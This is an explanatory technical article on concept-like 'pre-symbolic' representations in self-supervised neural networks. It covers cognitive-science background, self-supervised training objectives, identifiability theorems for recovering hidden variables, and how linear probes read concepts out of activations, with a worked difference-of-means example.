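# Pre-symbolic internal representations in self-supervised neural networks

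## Background: representations, symbols and training without labels

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. A photograph enters as pixel values, each layer combines the numbers it receives into a new list, and the last layer produces the output. The list that a layer computes for an input is the network's *representation* of that input at that layer. A list of numbers is also a vector, so a layer with 768 units gives every photograph a position in a 768-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units to improve the network's outputs. These adjustments also shape the vectors in the middle layers, which nobody writes by hand.

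In supervised training, people label each photograph, for example as "dog" or "teapot", and training moves the network's output closer to that label. *Self-supervised learning* uses no human labels and takes its targets from the data itself, such as a hidden patch of an image or the next frame of a video. Networks trained this way still often represent photographs of dogs in one part of activation space and photographs of teapots in another.

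### The word "dog" and the region for dogs

The written word "dog" is a *symbol*, meaning a discrete unit with an arbitrary form that can be recombined with other units according to rules. Its letters do not resemble a dog, and the French word for the same animal is *chien*. The word "dog" can appear in any number of grammatical sentences, and it means the same thing in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

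A network might map a thousand photographs of dogs to points that fill a region of their own. Membership is a matter of degree. A Labrador in plain view may lie near the middle, and a wolf, or a poodle half hidden by a sofa, may lie towards the edge. A point's position also carries information, because similar inputs lie close together. A *pre-symbolic representation* is a graded vector code of this sort that groups inputs in a concept-like way, although nobody supplied a label or word for the concept. The region has no name, and so far nothing allows a rule to combine it with a region for biting.

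The term "pre-symbolic" has no standard definition. Older writing on the mind uses several related terms ("subsymbolic", "nonsymbolic", "subconceptual"), while most machine-learning papers use the word "features". The prefix "pre-" can also mislead, because it suggests an early stage that leads to symbols, and many of these networks never acquire any.

### Four sources of the idea

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, opposed the view that intuition runs on unconscious rules whose symbols mean roughly what words mean. He proposed instead that a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, each of which takes part in many such patterns, so no single unit stands for "dog". He called the activities of single units subsymbols and placed them on a level between neurons and consciously used concepts. One of his examples is a model of the English past tense that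 represents "go" as a large pattern over fine-grained features of sound. Unlike symbols, such patterns can be close together or far apart, and these distances largely determine how the model generalises. In 1988 modellers mostly borrowed the features from existing theories. Smolensky also described analysing the representations that networks develop during training, but judged the progress so far modest.

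Unlike Smolensky, who began with networks, Harnad (1990) began with symbols and asked in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* how they get their meaning. His eight-part definition of a symbol system requires, in short, that explicit rules manipulate arbitrary tokens purely by their shape, that the tokens combine into composite strings, and that the whole system can be interpreted systematically. A learner with no first language and only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary has plenty of such tokens but can never learn from them what anything means. Harnad therefore proposed grounding elementary symbols in two kinds of nonsymbolic representation. Iconic representations are analog copies of the sensory input an object produces, and are enough to judge how alike two horses look. Categorical representations keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from anything they might be confused with. A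 person who has never seen a zebra could recognise one from the description "horse with stripes", provided the names "horse" and "stripes" are grounded.

The region for dogs is closest to Harnad's categorical representation. Harnad assigned the search for invariant features to neural networks, but he assumed that the networks would receive the names as feedback. A self-supervised network that finds such features does so without the names.

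Gärdenfors added a geometry. In Gärdenfors (2004), *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, the building blocks are quality dimensions such as pitch, brightness and weight, which people and other animals can represent without any language. Distance in the resulting space stands for dissimilarity. A natural concept is a convex region: if two points $v_1$ and $v_2$ belong to it, so does every point between them. In ordinary Euclidean space this means

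$$v_1, v_2 \in C \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda v_1 + (1-\lambda)v_2 \in C \quad \text{for } 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Vowels are a good example. The frequencies of the first and second formants, two resonances of the voice, are generally enough to identify a vowel, and in measurements of American speech the examples of each vowel fill a convex region of the plane defined by those two frequencies. The account also explains why some members of a category seem more typical than others, since a convex region has a middle. Conversely, assigning every point to the nearest of a set of typical examples divides the space into convex cells. Gärdenfors proposed convexity as a necessary condition on natural concepts, though perhaps not a sufficient one, and conceded that the relevant dimensions were barely known even for something as ordinary as shape.

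Smolensky holds that an exact account of intuitive processing generally exists only at the level of units, and that descriptions in terms of concepts approximate it. Gärdenfors instead treats symbols, geometry and connections as three levels of resolution, each needed for some purposes. This disagreement matters for any claim to have found "the dog region" of a network, because that region could be a working part of the computation or a convenient summary of it.

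Zhong, Cangelosi and Wermter (2020) use the word "pre-symbolic" in *Towards a self-organizing pre-symbolic neural model representing sensorimotor primitives*, with infants before speech in mind. One robot moved a yellow or green ball along one of two curves while another robot watched. The observer's network received the ball's coordinates and had to predict the next ones. Training adjusted the values of two special units in the network once per sequence instead of at every time step. After twenty trajectories, the value of one unit roughly separated the colours and the value of the other separated the curves. Given the two values for a newly observed trajectory and its first point, the network generated the rest of the movement. A circle, which the network had not seen before, produced values with the same signs as the square curve.

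The network was given no labels for colour or movement. However, a hand-written filter sent yellow and green balls to different input units, so the grouping by movement is better evidence of what the network learned by itself, although there were only two curves.

### Three tests of a concept-like code

Almost any set of vectors will show some pattern to a person who looks for one. Three tests make the claim harder to satisfy.

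The grouping test measures whether the code keeps instances of a category together even when they look different. A brown dog on grass may share more pixels with a brown cow on grass than with a white dog on a sofa. If the code still puts the two dogs together, it has grouped them by something other than colour and background.

In the readout test, researchers train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to pick out dogs from some of the frozen activations, then check whether it succeeds on new photographs, preferably of breeds not in its training set. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could work out the category by itself. This difficulty arises in practice. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018), a linear classifier identified speech sounds from a self-supervised audio network's activations with 64.6% accuracy,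 while a classifier with one extra layer reached 72.5% on the same activations.

A code can pass both tests even if the network doesn't use it. The intervention test checks whether deliberately changing the code changes the network's behaviour accordingly. For example, if a network's task is to fill in the hidden half of a dog, shifting the vector for the half-hidden dog towards the region for cats should make the network fill in something more like a cat, while leaving the grass behind it unchanged.

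*Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (Ferry, Ching and Kawai, 2023) combines all three kinds of evidence on a small scale. The researchers built boards of at most ten by ten cells, each with one or more invented objects on a uniform background. Each object was a fixed arrangement of tokens, roughly as eyes, nose and mouth make a face, and the same token could occur in several objects. A small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, had to fill in hidden cells. In its middle layers, the vectors of tokens that looked different but were semantically related temporarily converged. The resulting groups were linearly separable, and manipulating them changed what the network filled in. Whether the same happens with natural images is a harder question, because they do not come divided into discrete pieces as these boards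 did.

### Five training objectives

Training minimizes a number called the loss. None of the five losses below contains a term for dogs or any other concept. If a region for dogs forms, it forms because it helps lower the loss.

*Masked reconstruction* hides part of the input and asks for it back. In the masked autoencoder (MAE) of He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, an encoder processes the visible patches of an image and a small decoder predicts the pixels of the hidden set $M$:

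$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2 .$$

The loss rewards any regularity that helps to fill the gaps. A dog's shape helps predict where a missing ear should be, and the texture of the fur next to a gap helps predict what fills it. If the gaps are small, texture is enough. He and colleagues found that hiding 75% of the patches worked well, against a typical 15% for words in the language network BERT. As they hid more, the accuracy of a linear probe on the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rose from 54.6% to 73.5%. When the decoder had one block of layers instead of eight, the probe reached only 65.5%. In their explanation, the last layers of such a network specialise in reconstructing pixels, and a deeper decoder does this so that the encoder doesn't have to.

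*Contrastive learning* replaces reconstruction with recognition. van den Oord and colleagues introduced the InfoNCE loss, in which the network receives a context $c$, for instance the last stretch of a recording, and has to pick out the true continuation $x^{+}$ from $N$ candidates, the others being random samples:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{f(x^{+}, c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j, c)}\right].$$

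The score $f$ is high when context and candidate fit together. Lowering the loss raises a lower bound, $\log N - \mathcal{L}$, on the information they share. Local noise does not help with the prediction, because it does not carry over from one part of the signal to another. Accuracy depends heavily on how far ahead the network predicts. When the audio network predicted only two steps ahead (20 milliseconds), a linear classifier recognised 28.5% of speech sounds, hardly more than the 27.6% from an untrained network. With twelve steps, it recognised 64.6%.

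*When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives a form for images in which context and continuation are two altered views of one picture. The score is $\exp(s/\tau)$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity of their vectors and $\tau$ is a temperature. If the picture shows a dog and another picture of a dog is among the random samples, the loss pushes the second dog away just as it would an unrelated object. The objective directly rewards only grouping a picture with itself, so any wider grouping of dogs has to come from what the pictures have in common.

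*Self-distillation* drops the random samples. In DINO, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) presented in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, a student network has to match the output of a teacher network on a different crop of the same image. Both outputs are probabilities over $K$ slots to which nobody has assigned a meaning:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{\text{teacher}}^{(k)}(x)\,\log P_{\text{student}}^{(k)}(x').$$

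The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's earlier weights. The teacher receives only large crops of an image, while the student also receives small ones, so the loss favors representations in which a crop of a dog's paw carries information about the whole dog.

A network could also minimise this loss by producing the same output for every image, a failure known as collapse. DINO prevents this by centring and sharpening the teacher's output. Centring subtracts a running average so that no single slot dominates, and sharpening keeps the output from spreading evenly over all slots. To test the representation, Caron and colleagues classified each ImageNet picture by a vote among its nearest labelled neighbours in activation space. This method was correct for 78.3% of the pictures, although the network was trained without labels.

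*Prediction in latent space* sets the target inside the network's own code. The usual name for the design is joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder $f$ turns the visible context $x_c$ into a vector, and a predictor $p$ has to produce from it the vector of the target $x_t$. *Social-JEPA* (2026) gives the loss in one line:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert p(f(x_c)) - \mathrm{sg}(f(x_t)) \rVert^2 .$$

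The "sg", for stop-gradient, means that training treats the target as fixed. In the image version, from *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), the context is one block of an image and the targets are several other blocks. The predictor receives the positions of the target blocks. A second encoder, whose weights are again a moving average of the first encoder's, processes the full image to provide the target vectors. The loss rewards features of one part of a scene that can be predicted from another part. Unlike a pixel loss, it does not penalize leaving out details such as the exact position of each hair.

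That freedom makes collapse a persistent risk. *Var-JEPA* (2026) points out that an encoder with a constant output has zero loss, and that the stop-gradient and the averaging help in practice but don't remove this solution. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) offers a theory of when training avoids collapse. In this theory, each component of the code has a drive and a decay, and it survives if the ratio of drive to decay exceeds one. In the linear case, seven known remedies against collapse all act on this ratio.

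*Next-token prediction* is the objective of the GPT family of language models. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the loss is the improbability that the model gave to each token in view of those before it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Training a model to predict the next token favors representations that capture anything in the preceding text that narrows down what comes next. After "the dog began to", a model that represents what dogs do will assign a higher probability to "bark". In text, the prediction target is already a symbol.

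### Contact with text

Whether a network has been exposed to symbols depends on its training data, not its objective. BERT fills in missing words much as MAE fills in missing image patches, and van den Oord and colleagues applied the same contrastive loss to speech, images and books. A *text-free network* learns only from images, video, sound or movement. An image-text network learns to match pictures with captions. A language model learns from text, and many recent ones also learn from images.

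Only networks trained without text give a clean test of whether concept-like codes can arise without symbols. Suppose a language model has a region for dogs in its representation space. English speakers had already drawn the boundary of that category, and the training text reflects it, so the model could have learned the region from how people use the word. Captions have a similar effect, since a caption containing "dog" is a loose label. Kaiming He and colleagues make a related point when they contrast language, a human-generated signal dense with meaning, with images, which are natural signals full of redundancy. Language models can still show what form a concept takes inside a network, but they are poor evidence of where the concept came from.

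Human categories influence training even when it uses no text. People assembled ImageNet around named kinds of object, so those names affect what a network learns from the pictures even if it never receives them as labels. Designers also decide which alterations count as views of the same thing, and recolouring pictures builds in the assumption that colour matters little. They often choose settings, such as MAE's masking ratio, by results on labelled data. Speech is a borderline case, because the recordings contain spoken words but no text. All these influences provide much weaker guidance than a label on every picture.

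Animals provide a comparison that involves no text, and their sense of place is the best-studied case. A *cognitive map* is an internal representation of how places or items relate to one another, which an animal can use to infer things it has never directly experienced, such as a shortcut. A *place cell* is a neuron that fires when the animal is at one particular location, while a *grid cell* fires at many locations that form a triangular lattice across the ground.

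## What the training objective guarantees about the code

None of the five training losses is defined in terms of concepts, so a network could place its representations of dog photographs in a region of almost any shape. Many trained networks have a simpler layout, in which a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, this is generally true, and networks represent several concepts at once by adding their vectors.

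The classic example comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that a network learns for each word in a collection of text. If gender has a direction, the step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". If the two steps are also equally long, arithmetic with words works:

$$v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{man}} + v_{\text{woman}} \approx v_{\text{queen}} .$$

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) uses this example and cites a 2013 study of word vectors by Mikolov, Yih and Zweig as early evidence for such directions. But word vectors are learned from text, and symmetries in how words occur together could produce parallel steps by themselves. In a network trained without text, any such directions must come from the data, the objective and the architecture.

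### Recovering hidden variables

Suppose each image depends only on a few hidden variables $z = (z_1, \dots, z_N)$, such as the position and size of a ball and the brightness of the light. An unknown process $g$, such as a camera, turns them into data $x = g(z)$. Training produces an encoder $f$ that receives only $x$. The question is how the code $h(z) = f(g(z))$ relates to $z$.

*Identifiability* is a guarantee that every encoder with the lowest possible loss recovers $z$ up to a stated transformation. If that transformation is linear, so that $h(z) = Az$ with an invertible matrix $A$, then changing variable $i$ by an amount $\delta$ always has the same effect:

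$$h(z + \delta e_i) - h(z) = \delta a_i .$$

Here $e_i$ is a unit step in variable $i$ and $a_i$ is the $i$-th column of $A$. Enlarging the ball moves the code in the same direction regardless of the ball's position or the brightness of the light. A proof of linear identifiability therefore also proves the linear representation hypothesis for these variables.

Unpaired images are not enough for such a guarantee, because many different choices of hidden variables and $g$ produce the same distribution of images. Self-supervised training adds information about which images belong together.

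Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that contrastive training can recover $z$ up to a rotation or reflection. They assume that $g$ never maps two values of $z$ to the same image, that $z$ lies on a unit sphere, and that all points of the sphere are equally likely. In a positive pair (two related views), the second value $\tilde z$ follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere:

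$$p(\tilde z \mid z) \propto \exp(\kappa\, z^{\top}\tilde z).$$

Nearby values are therefore the most likely to be paired, and $\kappa$ controls how close paired values tend to be. The proof also assumes that the encoder is differentiable, is flexible enough to match this distribution, and has outputs on a sphere of the right dimension and radius. Finally, it assumes that training reaches the global minimum and that the number of negative samples goes to infinity.

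The proof has three steps.

1. With many negative samples, the sum in the denominator of the contrastive loss approaches an average over the whole sphere. That average is the normalising constant of a distribution $q_h(\tilde z \mid z) \propto \exp(h(z)^{\top}h(\tilde z)/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. Up to a constant, the loss becomes the cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners $p$ and the model's distribution $q_h$.
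2. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal. Equating the exponents gives $h(z)^{\top}h(\tilde z) = \tau\kappa\, z^{\top}\tilde z$ for every pair, so the code preserves all dot products up to a constant factor.
3. Preserving dot products on a sphere means preserving all angles between points. Only a rotation or a reflection does this, so $h$ is an orthogonal matrix times a constant.

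To test the result, Zimmermann and colleagues scrambled ten variables with a random network and trained an encoder on the output. They measured recovery with $R^2$, the share of variance explained by a linear regression between the code and the true variables. $R^2$ was 0.67 for the scrambled data, 0.994 for the contrastive code, and 0.997 for an encoder trained to predict the true variables. It stayed above 0.98 in eleven other settings that broke the assumptions about the distributions. It fell sharply only when the true variables were more tightly clustered than the partners in a positive pair, because the loss can then no longer separate positive pairs from negative ones.

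### Two theorems for predictive training

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) extended the approach to joint-embedding architectures. LeJEPA is a version without a predictor. Its loss pulls the codes of two views together, and a regulariser prevents collapse by driving the distribution of codes towards a standard Gaussian. The theorem assumes a world whose variables are themselves independent standard Gaussians, with views related by

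$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise. If the code is exactly Gaussian and has as many dimensions as $z$, the lowest alignment loss requires $h(z) = Qz$, with $Q$ a rotation or reflection.

The argument splits each component of the code into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, using the Hermite polynomials. Their shares of the variance, $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$, sum to one. In this Gaussian world a part of degree $d$ has correlation $\rho^d$ between the two views, so the component as a whole has correlation

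$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \le \rho .$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, the agreement between the two views is 0.9 for a linear component, 0.81 for a purely quadratic one and 0.73 for a purely cubic one. Any curvature lowers this agreement, so only a linear code attains the maximum.

Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse. Among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and the same distribution in both views, only Gaussian variables guarantee linear recovery. For other distributions, the feature best aligned with a variable still consistently rises or consistently falls as the variable increases, but equal changes in the variable can produce unequal changes in the feature. A code might then keep balls in order of size without having a single direction for size.

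Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, analyze an objective that makes the codes probable under a predictive model and keeps their entropy high, so that they stay spread out. They prove that at the optimum the code recovers the latent variables up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). The theorem assumes that, in both the world and the model, the next state equals a prediction from the past plus Gaussian noise of constant covariance. The prediction may be nonlinear, and the theorem does not specify the overall distribution of the variables. The encoder must also be invertible on the data, and the predictions must cover the latent space.

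This guarantee comes from the noise. The possible next states form a Gaussian cloud of the same shape around every predicted state, and their codes must form such clouds too. A map from states to codes that bent the space would distort some clouds more than others. In a simulation with swirl-distorted images of a moving dot, the code recovered the dot's position with $R^2 = 0.94$. Models with a stop-gradient, such as the video network V-JEPA, use a rougher substitute for the entropy, which gave only approximate recovery on this task.

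Latent prediction is attractive partly because the code can leave out details, which an invertible encoder cannot do. *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance* (Mikulasch and Zenke, 2026) therefore lets each observation depend on a signal $s$ and on nuisance that adds no information about the context beyond what $s$ provides. With Gaussian prediction errors, $s$ is still an affine function of the code. The strongest assumption is that training reaches a perfect optimum, where the model matches the distribution of codes exactly and the code retains all predictable information. The code is forced to drop the nuisance only if it has just as many dimensions as the signal. In simulations with twenty signal variables, the results also depended heavily on how entropy was estimated. Two estimators gave an $R^2$ of 0.98 or more, and two others gave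 0.67 and 0.44.

### A readable code without a unit for each variable

Recovery up to a rotation does not give each variable its own unit. Take a scene with two independent Gaussian variables, the position $z_1$ of a ball and the brightness $z_2$ of a small lamp in the corner, and a network with the two units

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

If $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 1$, then $u_1 = 2.12$ and $u_2 = 0.71$. A linear probe recovers both the position and the brightness exactly, because $(u_1 + u_2)/\sqrt 2 = z_1$ and $(u_1 - u_2)/\sqrt 2 = z_2$. Each unit alone has a correlation of about 0.71 with the position and about ±0.71 with the brightness. Raising $u_1$ by one moves the ball by 0.71 and also brightens the lamp by 0.71. To move only the ball, one has to change both units by the same amount.

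No statistic of the code distinguishes the mixed variables from the originals, because the density of a standard Gaussian depends only on the distance from the origin, which the mixing preserves ($u_1^2 + u_2^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2$). Some other distributions have preferred axes. For variables in a box, Zimmermann and colleagues proved that a contrastive loss with a suitable distance measure recovers the individual variables up to order, sign and scale.

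For the Gaussian case, *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) uses the way the data depend on the variables. The ball affects the pixels along its path and the lamp affects those in the corner, while each mixed unit affects both sets. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest such dependencies. It provably finds the individual variables, up to order and sign, if no two of them affect exactly the same set of observations and their effects do not cancel. Raw pixels can easily violate the first condition. For example, if a ball can roll anywhere in the picture, its horizontal and vertical positions affect the same pixels.

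### When the views leave a variable unchanged

The von Mises–Fisher assumption has a consequence that is easy to overlook. Every value of $z$ can in principle be the partner of every other, even if distant partners are rare. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, isolate this requirement as the *diversity condition*: for almost every starting point $z$, any region $A$ of the latent space that has positive probability overall must also have positive probability as the location of a partner,

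$$P(z \in A) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P(\tilde z \in A \mid z) > 0 .$$

The guarantee requires every property of the image to vary across positive pairs, and ordinary image alterations rarely satisfy this condition. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after cropping and recolouring, so both images in every positive pair show the same kind of object.

Zaliaduonis and colleagues split the variables into a part $u$ that both views share and a part $v$ that varies, and proved that the code with the lowest loss is not a rotation. Shrinking $v$ by a small amount brings the two views' codes closer together and barely reduces how evenly the codes cover the sphere. Every rotation therefore has a higher loss than some distorted map, even with a larger network.

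In the experiments, the hidden variables were points on an ordinary sphere, and five different processes turned them into data. With full diversity, a plain multilayer network reached an $R^2$ of 0.99 or 1.00 on all five. Fixing one coordinate within each pair lowered it to between 0.05 and 0.13 for three of them. One of these three passed the variables on unaltered, yet linear regression could recover little of them from the trained code, even though the encoder had received them directly as input. The other two processes gave 0.25 and 0.72, the latter varying widely between runs. The theorem covers only a slight distortion, and the measured losses are far larger.

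One repair draws the negative samples from points that share the fixed coordinate with the starting point. Rotations then reach the lowest possible loss, but other maps can too, and $R^2$ was between 0.60 and 0.65. The procedure also requires knowing which variables stay fixed. Encoders built to mirror the inverse of $g$ scored higher, from 0.88 to 1.00, but their designers had supplied much of the solution. Real architectures build in weaker assumptions, such as the assumption in convolutional networks that neighbouring pixels are related. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, removing cropping from the alterations widened the gap in probe accuracy between a convolutional network and a plain multilayer one.

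Designers partly intend the violation for concepts such as "dog". Earlier proofs that Zaliaduonis and colleagues cite show that training on such pairs can isolate the unchanged variables as a block, though possibly in a curved form. The code may therefore still group images of dogs together even when it has lost the geometry of the scene.

### How well natural data fit the assumptions

Researchers cannot compute $R^2$ for natural photographs because nobody knows the true variables behind them. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) add in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* that researchers also cannot check the contrastive theorem's assumption about positive pairs without those variables.

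Klindt and colleagues ran a partial test by training LeJEPA on pictures of a simulated robot arm, whose two joint angles are known. $R^2$ reached 0.95 with Gaussian pairs of angles, but with pairs taken from the arm's movements towards goals, the angles never explained more than half of the variance in the code. The code predicted the angles better, with $R^2$ values of 0.80 and 0.78 at the most favourable time gap. The movements broke several assumptions at once: the angles were not Gaussian, one joint changed faster than the other, and the joints had limits.

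For photographs, the same researchers trained linear probes to predict nine factors from ImageNet-X, a version of ImageNet annotated with how the pictures vary. Average balanced accuracy was 0.677 for LeJEPA, 0.589 for DINO trained on the same images, and 0.555 for raw pixels. This matches the direction the theory predicts, but the margin over pixels is modest, and the annotated factors may not be the variables that generated the pictures.

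Categories fit the theorems poorly. The LeJEPA theorem assumes independent Gaussian variables, but the difference between a dog and a teapot is discrete, and category is not independent of background, since dogs appear on grass more often than teapots do. Klindt and colleagues argue that relevant variables often sum many small influences and so tend towards a Gaussian, but they present this only as an argument. They also proved that small departures from the optimum cause only small errors, but this bound still assumes Gaussian variables.

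A weaker guarantee requires few assumptions about the world. Nelson and colleagues distinguish structural identifiability, in which the code matches the hidden variables, from statistical identifiability, in which repeated training runs lead to the same code. They proved that statistical identifiability holds approximately for the inner layers of masked autoencoders and GPT-style models, up to rotation, reflection and shift. The maximum discrepancy between runs is proportional to $\sqrt{2L + L^2}$, where $1 + L$ bounds how far the later layers stretch or shrink distances locally. The bound loosens quickly, since a stretch of only one per cent gives a factor of 0.14. Even if two runs agree, both could have mixed the same hidden variables together.

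### How parallel directions form during training

The theorems so far describe the optimum, but Yang and colleagues solved for the path training takes towards it in a small case with two binary concepts, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). They subtract the average code of red circles from that of red squares, do the same for blue, and take the cosine $\alpha$ of the angle between the two differences. If $\alpha = 1$, shape has the same direction for both colours, and a shape classifier trained only on red objects is most likely to work on blue ones.

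What lowers $\alpha$ is an interaction, a component of the code in which the effect of shape depends on colour. If $\nu$ is the strength of the interaction relative to that of shape, then $\alpha = (1-\nu)/(1+\nu)$. The same ratio describes the inputs ($\nu_x$) and the training targets ($\nu_y$). For a linear network with one hidden layer, under symmetry assumptions and with output weights that are always optimal, training ends at

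$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}} .$$

Suppose the shape directions are perpendicular in the inputs ($\nu_x = 1$, $\alpha = 0$) and nearly parallel in the targets ($\nu_y = 1/9$, $\alpha = 0.8$). The code then ends at $\alpha = 0.5$. It would end at exactly $\alpha = 1$ if either the inputs or the targets contained no interaction. Clean labels contain none, but targets taken from raw data usually do.

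When $\nu_x\nu_y$ is below one, $\alpha$ rises above its final value during training and then declines. The smaller the initial weights, the closer the peak comes to 1 and the longer $\alpha$ stays near it, so a network can look more orderly if training stops early than if it runs to completion. Adding layers raises the final value of $\alpha$ if the targets are more orderly than the inputs.

Nonlinearity tends to make directions less parallel. Yang and colleagues proved that, in very wide networks, applying either of two common nonlinear functions, leaky ReLU or the S-shaped error function, multiplies $\alpha$ by a factor between 0 and 1. With ReLU, clean targets no longer guarantee $\alpha = 1$, and the geometry of the inputs matters more.

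They then removed one nonlinearity from trained networks, in the block just before the layer they measured. In DINOv3, a self-supervised image network, this raised or preserved $\alpha$ for shape in every layer. In the language model Gemma 4, it raised $\alpha$ for all 18 concepts tested, but probes gained only about one percentage point on average. Both networks use GELU, a nonlinear function that the proof does not cover, so these results suggest that the effect is more general than the proof shows.

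### Concepts that different models must share

Identifiability compares a code with the world, whereas *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) compares two models with each other, partly because researchers have measured similar codes in separately trained networks. Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. Each hidden variable must satisfy *mediation*, meaning that once its value is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable Bob has chosen.

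Alice's variable must also satisfy *redundancy*, meaning that $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine it alone. A variable with both properties is a *natural latent*. Redundancy is sufficient because anything that can be determined from each observation alone is information they share, and all shared information passes through Bob's variable. It is necessary because Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his hidden variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's variable must be computable from either one.

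The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. It can be estimated from any sizeable portion of the gas, and distant portions are nearly independent once the temperature is known. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph, but the patches also share the lighting, so colour alone does not mediate between them. Many sets of observations have no natural latent.

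The theorem tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 flips. Either batch almost always reveals which side comes up more often, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits when one batch is used to predict the other. The theorem implies that any model that tracks the bias also determines the more frequent side, to within about 0.12 bits.

The guarantee applies only to models that account for everything the two observations share, which a trained network may not do. It also allows the function from Bob's variable to Alice's to be nonlinear. Bob's network could encode the temperature of the gas completely, but along a curve from which a linear probe recovers it poorly.

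## Reading concepts out with probes

A more flexible probe could still read the temperature off such a curve, so a probe's score depends on the probe as well as the network. Most of the difficulty of probing is in separating these two contributions.

### Fitting and testing a probe

To find out whether an image network distinguishes dogs from teapots, a researcher takes six steps.

1. Freeze the network, so that its weights stay the same throughout.
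2. Run photographs through it and record the activations of one layer.
3. Label each activation vector "dog" or "teapot".
4. Fit the probe to some of the labelled vectors.
5. Measure its accuracy on the others.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for other layers, to see where in the network the category becomes readable.

In its image experiments, for example, *When Softmax Fails at the Top* trained the probe on 80% of the labelled training photographs, checked it on the remaining 20%, and computed the final score on a separate test set.

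A linear probe must be tested on held-out photographs because, in a layer with 768 units, it can almost always fit 769 vectors perfectly, even if their labels are random.

### Two linear probes

A logistic probe computes a weighted sum of the activations $x$ and turns it into a probability:

$$P(\text{dog} \mid x) = \sigma(w^{\top}x + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}} .$$

Fitting chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that make the training labels most probable. A difference-of-means probe needs no such search. It subtracts the average teapot vector from the average dog vector,

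$$\theta = \mu_{\text{dog}} - \mu_{\text{teapot}},$$

and classifies a new vector as a dog if $\theta^{\top}(x - m) > 0$, where $m$ is the midpoint between the two averages.

Suppose a layer has only two units, and eight photographs produce these activations:

| | Dim | Dim | Bright | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teapots | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (4, 5) | (5, 4) |
| Dogs | (4, 2) | (5, 1) | (7, 5) | (8, 4) |

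The averages are (3, 3) for teapots and (6, 3) for dogs, so $\theta = (3, 0)$ and $m = (4.5, 3)$. A new photograph with activations (6, 2) scores $3 \times 1.5 + 0 \times (-1) = 4.5$. The score is positive, so the probe classifies it as a dog.

The same rule misclassifies two of the original eight. The bright teapot at (5, 4) scores 1.5 and the dim dog at (4, 2) scores −1.5, because brightness raises the first unit too. Logistic regression avoids these errors. Without a penalty on large weights, it tends towards the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second unit from the first and so largely cancels the brightness. Every teapot then scores −1 or 1 and every dog scores 2 or 4, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them.

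But each dog in the table equals the teapot above it plus (3, 0), which is $\theta$, so replacing a teapot with a dog changes the code along $\theta$ and not along (1, −1). The second unit has the same four values for both categories, and the logistic probe uses it only to remove interference.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe this weakness of logistic regression in their search for a direction that separates true from false statements in language models. For new data from the same distribution as the training data, they correct the difference of means with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations within each class:

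$$P(\text{true} \mid x) = \sigma(\theta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x).$$

In the example, this correction turns (3, 0) into a multiple of (5, −4), which also classifies all eight photographs correctly with the threshold at the midpoint. They keep the plain $\theta$ for the direction of the concept itself.

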